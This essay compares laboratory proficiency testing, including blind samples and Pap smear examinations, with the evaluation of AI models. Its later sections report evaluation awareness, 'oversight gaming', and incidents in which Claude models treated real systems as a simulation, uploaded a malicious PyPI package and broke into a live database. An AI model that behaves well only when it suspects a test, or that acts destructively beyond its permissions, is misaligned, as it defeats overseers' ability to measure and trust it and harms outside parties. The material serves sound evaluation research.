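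CAP's reply holds for errors caused by bad calibration, but not for random errors caused by sloppy work. Suppose a laboratory's glucose results are right on average but vary at random, with a standard deviation of 6.25%. About 80% of them fall within the 8% acceptance limit, so the laboratory has a 74% chance of passing a round. If it runs each test sample four times and reports the average, the standard deviation halves, 99% of its results fall within the limit, and it passes 99.9% of the time. Its patients, whose blood it runs once, still get a result outside the limit one time in five. But if the laboratory's results all run 12% too high, the average will be 12% too high as well, so averaging doesn't help it pass.

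### Sending the same blood twice

The best way to measure the effect of special handling is to send a laboratory the same material twice, once as an open test and once as a *blind sample*, which looks like an ordinary patient's. Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001) did this in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* with up to 42 certified laboratories that measured lead in blood. They took samples from up to 72 batches of blood that two state programmes had prepared for proficiency testing, and submitted them disguised as routine patient specimens. The same laboratories also received samples from those batches openly.

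Under CLIA's limits at the time, 4.5% of the open results and 17.7% of the blind results were unacceptable. A laboratory with those average rates would have failed about one open round in 50 and more than one blind round in five.

The averages hide large differences between laboratories. In the first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories did measurably better on open samples than on blind ones. Six of the 13 might still have passed on their blind results. Seven of the 22 passed the open tests but scored below 80% overall on blind samples, and two of those seven had discrepancies large enough to warrant further investigation.

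Parsons and colleagues concluded that about 60% of laboratories make a special effort on open samples, but that the difference is usually too small to matter clinically or to change whether a laboratory passes. This partly supports CAP. But nearly a third of the laboratories in the first phase looked acceptable only when they knew they were being tested, and regulators most need to find those laboratories. The error limit for lead at low concentrations was 4 micrograms per decilitre, twice what it is now, so differences too small to affect whether a laboratory passed in 2001 could do so today.

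Studies of drug testing also found worse results on blind samples. Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, recruited fifty commercial laboratories and sent each one urine samples, some drug-free and others spiked with commonly abused drugs at levels that casual use would produce. The laboratories missed more drugs in the blind samples than in the open ones, but the researchers found the results hard to compare because they had so much trouble running the blind part.

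A few years earlier, Hansen and colleagues at CDC had sent blind urine samples to 13 laboratories and found error rates of up to 100% for some drugs. But Frings and colleagues reported in 1989 that 31 laboratories were 97% accurate under blind conditions. Laboratories can evidently do good work without knowing they are being tested, so poor blind results in one group of laboratories don't predict the results in another.

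Two other comparisons are harder to interpret. Reilly (1999), in *Evaluation of mycology laboratory proficiency testing*, compared how 188 New York laboratories identified fungi in open tests with how 88 of them identified the same species from patients. Error rates were similar for *Candida albicans*, the most common cause of thrush, but significantly higher in patients' specimens for its relatives *Candida tropicalis* and *Candida glabrata*. The laboratories may have taken extra care with the open samples, or those samples may have been easier to identify, because the programme sent out textbook examples of each fungus grown under ideal conditions.

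New York also tested whether preparation matters. Rej reports that the state mailed laboratories four sets of samples for measuring gases and acidity in blood, and that inspectors brought a fifth set on unannounced visits. Laboratories averaged 91.6% on the mailed samples and 87.6% on those the inspectors brought. Before a scheduled test, a laboratory can recalibrate its instrument or replace a worn electrode, but an unannounced visit leaves no time for that. But the staff knew in both cases that they were being graded, so the four-point gap doesn't measure the effect of any extra care they took while running the samples.

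In two decades of reviewing test records and inspections, Rej found that special handling sometimes made laboratories do worse on test samples because it departed from their routine.

### Why blind samples are rare in medicine

Parsons and colleagues suggested using blind samples occasionally, as a deterrent. Clinical laboratories seldom receive them because they are hard to disguise.

To send a hospital laboratory a blind glucose sample, the provider needs an invented patient, a real doctor willing to order the test, and a tube of blood that looks freshly drawn. The tube has to arrive with the day's other specimens, and someone has to pay for the test. If the glucose is dangerously high, the laboratory may urgently phone the doctor about the invented patient. Afterwards, someone has to remove the result from the medical records. A provider with 5,000 participants would have to do this thousands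 of times per round.

Ordinary test samples avoid these problems because staff can easily recognise them. Peterson and colleagues note that the samples usually come in different containers from patient samples, and that staff often have to flag them in the laboratory's computer so that it doesn't create a patient record. The results go to the proficiency testing provider rather than to a doctor.

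Blind samples test more than the laboratory's analysis, even when staff cannot tell them from patient samples. Rej points out that they enter the process earlier than open samples and leave it by the ordinary reporting route. A wrong result may therefore come from a mislabelled tube or a clerk's typing error. Including these errors helps show what happens to patients, but it makes the difference between blind and open scores an unreliable measure of the extra effort laboratories put into samples they know are tests.

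A middle course is for inspectors to watch some laboratories as they process test samples, as the Joint Commission suggested to the HHS Office of Inspector General. CLIA required a programme of on-site proficiency testing, but by April 1989 HCFA was still only considering a trial. Another reviewer proposed varying the identification codes on the samples, so that laboratories wanting to compare answers could not tell whether they had received the same samples.

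### Where blind samples became routine

Workplace drug testing has fewer of these difficulties. Urine is easy to spike, and the laboratory normally sees a numbered bottle with no medical history. The employer already sends specimens to the laboratory, so it can add test samples without making up a doctor who ordered them. HHS's guidelines for testing federal employees require blind samples to make up at least 3% of what each agency submits, up to a maximum of 400 a year. Most of these samples contain no drugs. Until 2018, the Department of Transportation had a similar rule for large employers of drivers, pilots and other transport workers.

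*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how quality staff at the Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence for criminal cases, create false cases and submit them as real ones. The programme covers toxicology, seized drugs, firearms, fingerprints, biological evidence, and digital and audio/video evidence. Before it began, the staff studied how evidence normally reached each section so that they could imitate the paperwork and packaging. The laboratory still takes the open tests that its accreditation requires, but only the false cases test the whole process, from the arrival of the evidence to the final report.

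In both settings, the people who submit the blind samples already have a role in the normal workflow. In medicine, a proficiency-test provider is outside that workflow and has to submit blind samples through a doctor.

### The evaluator that knows it is being graded

An AI evaluator could improve its performance in a graded round in all the ways that the Inspector General listed.

| Special handling in a laboratory | Possible counterpart for the bookkeeping evaluation |
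|---|---|
| Giving the sample to the best analyst | Using senior researchers in place of the usual graders |
| Spending more time and effort | Investigating every ambiguous reply, when the graders normally make a quick judgement |
| Running the sample several times | Setting the model 2,000 tasks instead of 200 |
| Discussing results with other laboratories | Asking another evaluator what it found |
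| Sending the sample elsewhere | Hiring a firm with better tools |

If a model's true rate of hiding mistakes is 7%, an evaluator's estimate of that rate has a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points with 200 tasks and about 0.6 with 2,000. An evaluator that ran 200 tasks for clients but 2,000 in a proficiency testing round would look about three times as precise in the round as it is for its clients.

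A provider could check some of this from records. Computer logs show how many tasks the evaluator ran, and timesheets show who worked on them and for how long. An inspector could compare these with records from the evaluator's last few commercial assignments. Phone calls to friends at other organizations would be hard to detect, as they are in laboratories.

Commercial pressure is harder to reproduce in a graded round, because no client is disappointed if the evaluator calls the model deceptive. In ordinary work, a developer may be paying the evaluator and hoping for a clean report before a launch. An evaluator that softens its findings for clients could therefore get every answer right in the round without special effort, and only a blind assignment would expose it.

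Such an assignment would in some respects be easier to arrange than a blind blood sample, because a model does not go stale and a copy is identical to the original. But it would need a developer to take the doctor's role. The company behind the bookkeeping assistant, for example, could commission an ordinary evaluation and supply a version with a planted tendency to hide mistakes. It would have to conceal the test through contract negotiations and weeks of technical questions. The evaluator might recognise traces of the planting, or wonder why the model was worse at bookkeeping than the one on sale. The company would also need to reveal the test before the evaluator published a warning about the altered version as if it were a real product.

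The disguise would be more convincing if the company sent several versions of the assistant for comparison, as it might before choosing one to release, and planted the tendency in only one of them. An evaluator could also copy Houston by having its own quality staff insert planted models into its work without telling the testers.

The larger obstacle is the small number of assignments. A drug-testing laboratory handles so many specimens that 3% of them is a substantial test. If 3% of an evaluator's assignments were blind, an evaluator with 20 assignments a year would receive a blind one about every 20 months. By the earlier calculation, it takes about 24 models to distinguish an evaluator who is right 80% of the time from one who is guessing, so collecting that many would take 40 years. Blind assignments this rare could deter carelessness and occasionally catch a serious failure, but the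 provider would still have to base its grades on open rounds.

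## What if the thing being measured changes, or notices the test?

An open round is fair only if every participant measures the same thing. For blood samples, this requires *homogeneity*, meaning that every vial in a batch has the same concentration of the analyte, and *stability*, meaning that the concentration stays the same from when the provider ships the vial until the laboratory analyses it. ISO 13528, an international standard on the statistics of proficiency testing, describes how to check both.

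Suppose a glucose sample has an assigned value of 126 mg/dL and the provider grades results with a standard deviation of 5 mg/dL. The provider picks at least ten vials at random and measures each twice. Two readings from the same vial differ only because of noise in the method, so the provider can subtract that noise to estimate how much the vials differ. The standard deviation between vials should be at most 0.3 times the grading standard deviation, or 1.5 mg/dL here. Differences of that size widen the spread of participants' results by only about 4%. To check stability, the provider measures some vials before dispatch and others after exposing them to conditions like those in shipping. The two averages should also agree within 1.5 mg/dL.

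Some analytes are *labile*, meaning they change quickly once blood has left the body. Cells use up oxygen and glucose, light breaks down bilirubin (the yellow pigment that builds up in jaundice), and ammonia rises as the tube stands. Laboratories therefore keep ammonia tubes on ice, shield bilirubin tubes from light, and measure blood gases within about half an hour, often on an instrument near the patient. Proficiency-testing providers can't post fresh arterial blood, so for blood gases they often send sealed glass ampoules of a solution containing dissolved gas. The ampoules keep well but are less commutable than real blood.

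Doctors also have to allow for changes inside the patient. Blood glucose rises after meals, so the usual test follows a fast. In another diabetes test, the patient drinks 75 grams of glucose and the laboratory measures their blood glucose two hours later. This test shows how the body responds under specified conditions, so it is a closer model for measuring a disposition than the fasting test.

### The same model, different answers

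A model's disposition can appear to change when the model hasn't, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured this by asking 40 model set-ups the same 180 questions twice. The questions tested self-interest, such as whether a model would seek more resources or access than its task needed. The share of acceptable answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two rounds. Most of the noise came from the models and little from the AI grader, so adding questions would improve precision more than improving the grader would.

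Noise like this can hide a real difference. Anthropic trained two versions of its Claude Mythos 5 model, one with extra training tasks meant to teach it to respect boundaries. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the run-to-run variation Anthropic had seen before. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving out the tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

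Abilities vary between runs too. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Some drop is expected, since a model with an independent 97% chance of being right each time gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The exam measures ability, so it doesn't show how much dispositions vary, but the same arithmetic applies to them. If the bookkeeping assistant hides mistakes 7% of the time, a client who gives it 20 jobs with an invoice missing has a 77% chance of being deceived at least once.

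### Settings, software and new versions

Averaging over enough runs removes random variation but not the effect of the setting. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that were subtly harmful. He then asked the self-interest questions with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how far each model's share of acceptable answers fell below that of a model trained only on correct advice.

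| Harmful share of training answers | Drop with reasoning on (points) | Drop with reasoning off (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

At 75%, one evaluator could correctly report no detectable change and another a drop of 30 points, even though both tested the same model files. Kaplan tested only two small models and changed them deliberately, so the effects may not be the same size in commercial products. But operators do switch reasoning off to save time and money.

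Wording also matters, and so does where it appears. Anthropic reran part of a Mythos 5 session and inserted a reminder of which systems the task covered. The model stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but stopped in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

The software around a model can limit what the model is able to do. In one of Anthropic's tests, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because Anthropic had set up the software wrongly. The model tried to give up seven more times and later broke into an outsider's machine. In a separate experiment, another model lost its target, but Anthropic had given it a working command for ending the task and promised no penalty for using it. That model gave up every time, within four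 turns of discovering the loss. An evaluator who measured recklessness without a working command would partly be measuring the software.

Developers also replace models. Kaplan cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The equivalent in laboratory testing would be a provider refilling a vial of blood without changing its label. Even openly announced versions can differ greatly. In a simulated hacking exercise, Anthropic found at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs with Mythos 5, 31% with Claude Opus 5 and 33% with Mythos 5.1. The automated auditor was trying to provoke such actions, so these rates don't measure how often they happen in ordinary use.

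Evaluators could handle these changes as laboratories handle labile analytes, by fixing the conditions and reporting them with the result, much as Kalkar and colleagues recommend. For the bookkeeping assistant, the conditions would include its instructions, its tools, the length of the jobs and whether reasoning was on. It is hard to know which conditions to list. Doctors know that food raises glucose and roughly how long the effect lasts, but Kaplan did not expect a reasoning setting to conceal most of a change in disposition. Other settings that matter may go unrecorded because nobody has thought of them.

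### When the model recognises the test

The stress of a blood test can raise a patient's level of the hormone prolactin, but blood already in the tube can't react to being tested, so a blind sample only has to fool the laboratory. A blind assignment for an AI evaluator also has to fool the model being evaluated. If the bookkeeping assistant notices that every job it receives has exactly one invoice missing, it may conclude that the jobs are a test, even if the company has completely deceived the evaluator's staff.

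One way to measure this *evaluation awareness* is to show a model transcripts and ask which ones came from tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested 12 models this way, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model's score is how often it would rank a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models.

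These scores also need calibration. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in how test-like the real transcripts seemed came from which model had produced them. A fixed set of questions that suited one model understated another's score by up to 0.08. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the scores measure what models can recognise when prompted, and the models might notice less without a prompt.

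Evaluators can also look for remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of being in an alignment evaluation in 14% of samples. Li and colleagues cite a rise in the rate from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the rate in its tests as extremely low. The rate depends on the test as well as the model, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic says that Mythos 5's awareness was significant and that the model did not always put it into words.

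A third method is to examine the model's internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for all six models studied, a simple classifier could use these activations to distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts. Outside evaluators often can't use this method because they have no access to the activations of commercial models.

More recent models make the problem worse. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, mentioned being evaluated much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did, although it generally revealed less in its reasoning. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested Astra, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests therefore gave no substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Kaplan cites another case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue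 an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. A clinical laboratory does much the same when it rejects a spoiled sample instead of reporting a result from it.

Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. Apollo Research initially found that GPT-5 deceived less where it showed more awareness of being tested, but this was because some test environments produced more awareness and less deception than others. Within a single environment, it found no consistent link. The changes on Kaplan's most test-like questions were also no smaller than on the rest. However, Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered activations linked to evaluation awareness and the model's safety-related behaviour changed. This is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation, but it shows only that awareness can affect behaviour, not that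 it did in any particular evaluation.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how a task will be graded, rewarded or monitored, from *oversight gaming*, in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result.

The bookkeeping evaluation shows how much oversight gaming could matter. Suppose the assistant suspects a test in 100 of the 200 tasks and hides its mistake in only one of them, but hides its mistake in 13 of the 100 tasks that seem real. The evaluator would count 14 cases and report a rate of 7%, but the rate would be 13% for clients whose jobs never look like tests. An evaluator with more convincing tasks would report a rate closer to 13%, and could fail under consensus grading.

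This seems to be a fault in the first evaluator's method, just as a laboratory is responsible if a common drug interferes with its glucose test, and a good proficiency test should reward realistic tasks. But a laboratory can check for interference by adding the drug to half of a sample and comparing the results. An evaluator can't make the same comparison because it has no tasks that it knows the model takes to be real.

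### The models that were told they were in a simulation

People usually worry that a model will behave better when it thinks it is being tested. In 2026, some of Anthropic's models did serious harm while treating real systems as part of a test.

Anthropic ran cybersecurity exercises, built by an outside partner, in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. It told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a configuration error, they did have access, and in four incidents they entered or attacked real systems. In its first account, published on 30 July, Anthropic said the models had treated these systems as part of the exercise. In September, after a longer investigation, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

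In the worst incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked a password or key that the model used to enter a security company's live database. In its reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as simulated, and it clearly labelled evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. When Anthropic later showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems.

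Anthropic then reran the session from just before the model committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead in roughly 45% of reruns, about as often as before. Only a plain statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload it in 22% of reruns.

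Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that it had reached a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because its name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. In reruns, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. Adding a business registration record, which made the company look more real, left the rate at about 67%. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and in those runs the model mostly just read pages and data. A firm instruction from the operator cut the rate to zero. This model's conduct apparently depended mainly on whether it had permission, which an evaluator who varied only the realism of the test would have missed.

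Anthropic later built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise. In every run with severe harm, the model's reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. The models were right, and because a harmful act against an imaginary company hurts nobody, it is fair to object to counting such acts as evidence of a bad disposition. But Mythos 5 had been wrong about PyPI, and Anthropic argues that models may not be able to tell reliably when their surroundings are real. Evaluators also can't correct for suspected evaluation awareness by assuming that true rates of harmful behavior are always higher than measured ones, because a model may behave better if it feels watched or worse if it thinks nothing is at stake.

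### An advantage over blood

Anthropic's reruns also show that an evaluator with a stored model and a complete record can go back to a chosen moment as often as it likes, change one thing and see what would have happened. No laboratory can do this, because a chemist cannot return a tube of blood to the exact condition it was in earlier.

This matters most when a single run happens to look good. In another of the incidents, an unreleased research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking it. Anthropic reran the model from that moment many times, for up to ten actions each time, and it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in each further stretch of ten actions, the probability of it stopping within 200 actions would be 68%. If the decisions were linked, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the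 truth. When it replaced the company's name with a fictional one, the model never backed off, so the real name had some effect, but a much weaker one than the original transcript suggests.

Copying also solves the provider's homogeneity problem. A provider could send the same version of the bookkeeping assistant to sixty evaluators without testing ten copies first, since a computer can confirm that the files are identical. No evaluator uses up the sample, so if one disputes its grade, the provider can rerun that evaluator's tasks on the same version years later, as long as the developer has kept that version and the software needed to run it.

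Even identical files can run under different conditions. Kaplan found that readings of the same unmodified model differed by up to about 3 percentage points between servers. To avoid this, a provider could host the model itself and give every evaluator the same set-up, including tools and reasoning setting. It could then run a fixed set of questions at the start and end of the round to check that nothing had changed. More runs would reduce the random error in each evaluator's result, but they would not show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

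## Can expert judgement be examined when experts disagree?

Even when every evaluator receives identical files, someone has to read what the model wrote and judge whether it hid a mistake. The closest laboratory equivalent is reading Pap smears. A slide holds tens of thousands of cells, and only a handful may be abnormal. The reader has to find them and judge how abnormal they are from signs such as the size, darkness and outline of each nucleus.

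Cells change gradually on the way to cancer, but the person reading them has to report a category. *Low-grade* lesions are mild changes that often disappear without treatment. *High-grade* lesions are more likely to become cancer and need prompt follow-up. Two careful readers can put the same cells in different categories. CLIA nevertheless requires each reader to be tested individually, which it requires of nobody else in the laboratory.

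### Ten slides in two hours

The eCFR requires everyone who reads Pap smears to take a two-hour test of ten glass slides each year and score 90%. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cytology; gynecologic examinations* sets four possible answers for each slide: unsatisfactory (too few cells, for example), normal or benign, low-grade lesion, and high-grade lesion or cancer. Each test must include at least one slide of each kind.

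A right answer scores ten points. Calling a high-grade lesion or cancer normal scores minus five, so a reader who makes that one mistake and no others gets 85 and fails.

Cytotechnologists and pathologists are scored differently on the test. Cytotechnologists pass anything abnormal to a pathologist, who makes the diagnosis, so they lose no marks for confusing low-grade with high-grade abnormalities and get half marks for calling a normal slide abnormal. CMS's *Informational Supplement* (2006) explains that physicians are scored more strictly because they are ultimately responsible for the diagnosis. Below is one invented set of answers scored under both schemes.

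| Slides | Reference answer | Candidate's answer | Points as a technologist | Points as a pathologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight slides | Various | All correct | 80 | 80 |
| One slide | Low-grade | High-grade | 10 | 5 |
| One slide | Normal | Low-grade | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **95 (pass)** | **85 (fail)** |

Pathologists who normally see only pre-screened slides can choose a test set that comes with a cytotechnologist's marks and diagnoses, so their scores partly reflect the cytotechnologist's work.

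A reader who fails takes another ten-slide test within 45 days. After a second failure, the reader needs remedial training, and a colleague must re-examine all the reader's new slides until the reader passes a 20-slide test. Anyone who fails that test must stop reading Pap smears until they have completed at least 35 hours of courses and passed another 20-slide test.

### Seventeen years from law to test

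Congress ordered this examination in 1988, but it did not start nationally until 2005. CMS's *Medicare, Medicaid, and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Program* (2009), a proposal to reform the test, gives the history. The main obstacle was the supply of slides. A provider can fill thousands of vials from one pool of serum, but every Pap smear is unique, so the provider has to collect slides individually and get experts to agree on each one. CDC estimated that a national programme needed 26,000 slides, but nobody bid when it sought a contractor in 1993 to supply them.

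Maryland began testing in 1995, but tested only people who read smears from its own residents. Wisconsin gave up because it could not find enough slides. CAP applied to run a national programme in 1997, but for years its submissions did not meet the rules. In 2004 CMS approved a programme from the Midwest Institute for Medical Education. The American Society for Clinical Pathology later took over that programme.

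Meanwhile, two consumer groups had sued over the time limit. The law requires testing to take place under normal working conditions as far as practicable. Readers could legally examine 100 slides in eight hours, or one every 4.8 minutes, while the test gave them 12 minutes per slide. A district court agreed with the groups in 1995, and HHS proposed cutting the test to 45 minutes. It received about 760 comments, nearly all opposed. Commenters pointed out that 100 slides was a maximum, that test sets contain far more abnormal slides than a normal day's work, and that the stains and answer forms might be unfamiliar. After an appeals court sent the matter back, HHS kept the two-hour limit.

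The commenters' point about abnormal slides was reasonable, but the extra time is a form of special handling, like a laboratory running a test sample four times. A test with extra time shows how well someone can read a slide, which may not be how well they read the ninetieth slide of the day.

CDC tried to find out whether test scores reflect ordinary work. A contractor rescreened 500 past slides from each of 85 readers and compared the results with the readers' scores on a ten-slide test. The correlation was moderate, so the test gives some information about how well readers do their ordinary work. But the contractor did not get three pathologists to agree on each of the 42,500 rescreened slides, so the rescreening results also contained errors.

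### Who fails

The table shows the percentage of each group that passed on the first attempt. It combines CMS's *Cytology Proficiency Test Results* (2022) with its more recent *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics*.

| | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cytotechnologists | 93 | 97 | 98 | 98 | 97 |
| Pathologists working with a cytotechnologist | 90 | 97 | 98 | 98 | 97 |
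| Pathologists working alone | 67 | 92 | 90 | 89 | 84 |
| Everyone | 91 | 97 | 98 | 98 | 97 |
| Number tested | 12,831 | 12,070 | 10,740 | 9,543 | 8,535 |

(For 2015, CMS reports a 90% pass rate for pathologists working with a cytotechnologist, but its own counts, 5,367 passes out of 5,457, give 98%.) Only 183 pathologists working alone took the test in 2025, and 29 of them failed. In a group that small, the pass rate varies considerably by chance from year to year, but it has always been the lowest.

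Very few people have to stop work because they fail the Pap smear proficiency test. According to *Final 2005 National Cytology Proficiency Testing Results*, 1,177 people failed the first test that year, 110 failed the second and eight failed the third. About a hundred people who failed a test do not appear in the figures for the next one. Some of them may have stopped reading Pap smears because of the test, and the pass rates would not show this.

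George Nagy, a pathologist and critic of the test, saw these retests as evidence that most failures were bad luck. In an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (2008), he notes that 9% of all readers failed the first test and 10% of those who retook it failed again. If the first test had identified the weak readers, those who failed it should have done much worse than average the second time.

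The results by profession partly support him. Cytotechnologists failed 7% of first tests and 4% of second ones, and pathologists with a cytotechnologist failed 10% and 8%. So among people doing the same job, a failure predicted very little about the next attempt. But pathologists working alone failed 33% of first tests and 34% of second ones, which is hard to explain by luck. The test seems able to detect a weak group but not to identify reliably which of its members are weak.

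### The profession's case against the test

Nagy's main complaint was that ten slides are too few. If each answer counted as right or wrong, a reader who is right 90% of the time would fail 26% of tests. A reader who is right 80% of the time would pass 38% of tests and have a 61% chance of passing within two attempts. With 20 slides, the weaker reader's chance of passing a test falls to about 21%. Nagy calculated that failing at least 90% of such readers would take 40 slides. These figures are only a guide, because the real test gives partial credit. New York, which had long run its own test, suggested 40 to 60 slides every five to ten years.

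Candidates can also exploit the rules. Each set of ten slides has at least one of every kind, so somebody who has found no high-grade lesion in the first nine knows that the tenth must show one. A technologist in doubt between normal and high-grade should always answer high-grade, because wrongly calling a normal slide high-grade loses five points, while calling a high-grade slide normal loses fifteen. If a technologist overcalls a real patient's slide and the pathologist agrees, a healthy woman may have a procedure that affects her fertility.

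The second objection is that the test is out of date. Moriarty, Fatheree and Laucirica (2009), in *Cytology PT*, wrote on behalf of CAP's cytology programme that the test reflects practice in 1988, before liquid-based slides, computer-assisted screening and tests for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer. Professional societies added that separating low-grade from high-grade lesions is not an exact science, and that both led to the same next step, a closer examination of the cervix. CMS answered that most laboratories still reported results in the four categories, and it required providers to offer slides prepared the way each laboratory prepares its own.

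Cytologists also see no reason to repeat the test every year. The College of American Pathologists has asked for an interval of at least three years, arguing that competent readers do not lose their skills quickly. When New York switched from annual to biennial testing, failure rates did not tend to rise. The counterargument is that a longer interval lets a weak reader who passed by luck keep working for longer. Nagy, despite his criticism, agreed that a test this short should stay frequent.

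The societies would have preferred to test each laboratory as a whole, as is done in chemistry. CMS replied that the law requires testing individuals and that Maryland's experience supported this requirement. Pathologists working alone had failed more often there, and a laboratory-wide score would probably have hidden this.

*Effect of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (1992) modelled the new Pap smear rules as a whole, including their possible effect on prices. If the rules cut the false-negative rate from 15% to 5%, they would prevent 66 invasive cancers per 100,000 women. Under moderate assumptions, that number fell to 11 if the rules also raised prices and put some women off screening.

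CAP's president wrote to CMS that the cytology testing programme "fails to measure competency" (CAP Today, *On cytology PT, CAP enlightens CMS*, 2009). CAP was by then an approved provider of the test. The House voted in 2005 to suspend the test and in 2008 to replace it with continuing education, but the Senate never acted on either bill. In 2009 CMS proposed a test of 20 slides every two years, with no automatic failure for missing one high-grade lesion. Lane's *In mandated cytology PT, fatal flaws remain* (2011) reports that most commenters still wanted education instead. CMS said that education would not satisfy the law, withdrew its proposal and kept the annual ten-slide test.

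CMS had also argued that its inspectors were still finding serious misdiagnoses when they rescreened laboratories' slides. This is a good reason to check slide readers in some way, but it is hardly evidence that the national test works, because the test had already been running for four years by then.

### Where the right answers come from

At least three pathologists must all agree on a slide's category before it can enter the test. The rules do not require them to decide independently. A biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue for examination, must also confirm any low-grade lesion, high-grade lesion or cancer.

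The biopsy is separate evidence from the same patient, so the reference answer depends on more than the pathologists' agreement about the slide. But a biopsy can miss the lesion, and a low-grade lesion may heal before anyone does the biopsy. In either case, the provider can't use the slide in the test, even if the three pathologists read it correctly.

Providers also have to *field-validate* their slides by checking how ordinary readers answer them and removing those that perform badly. The professional societies suggested at least 20 responses per slide, of which 90% should be correct. A comparison that CDC ran with Maryland shows why this helps. Three pathologists approved computer images made from glass slides that had been through years of testing, but readers failed to reach 90% agreement on four of the images. Without those four, the computer test and the glass test gave similar results.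 Slides also fade and break, so providers have to keep checking them.

Field validation makes the test easier, though. Suppose a slide comes from a woman whose biopsy showed cancer, and 30% of readers call it normal. The reference answer is correct, and it was important for her laboratory to get it right, but the slide would fail the societies' standard. Removing such slides leaves a set that nearly everyone reads correctly. If readers are right on 98% of those slides, about 98% of readers will pass a ten-slide test, which is roughly the pass rate since 2010.

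High pass rates therefore result partly from how providers choose the slides. CMS said that the 2006 sets were field-validated, and the failure rate fell from 9% in 2005 to 5% in 2006. Easier slides may not fully explain the drop, because readers also had a year to get used to the format.

The argument for removing disputed slides is that people shouldn't risk losing their jobs over answers that many competent colleagues would also give. The remaining test can catch somebody who misses plain lesions, but it provides little evidence of how anyone reads the hard slides.

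### How much experts disagree

The hard cases matter because experts disagree about them even with tissue, which is usually easier to interpret than loose cells. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) compared the diagnoses of 115 US pathologists with those of a panel of three experienced specialists. Each pathologist read 60 breast biopsies from a pool of 240. *Atypia* means abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it, and *ductal carcinoma in situ* (DCIS) is a growth of cancer-like cells still confined to the milk ducts.

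| Panel's diagnosis | Pathologists agreed | Called it more serious | Called it less serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no atypia | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% |

Overall agreement with the panel was 75%, but the set contained far more atypia than pathologists normally see, so the 25% disagreement overstates how often patients get a disputed diagnosis. Each pathologist also saw only one slide per case and could not ask a colleague. The panel's three members, working separately, gave the same diagnosis in only 75% of cases and settled the rest by discussion, so a pathologist counted as missing atypia may sometimes have agreed with one expert's initial diagnosis.

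Percentages like these can make readers look more reliable than they are, because two people who call nearly everything normal will agree most of the time by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance agreement. Suppose two readers each examine the same 100 smears.

| | Reader 2: abnormal | Reader 2: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1: abnormal | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Reader 1: normal | 8 | 72 | 80 |
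| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

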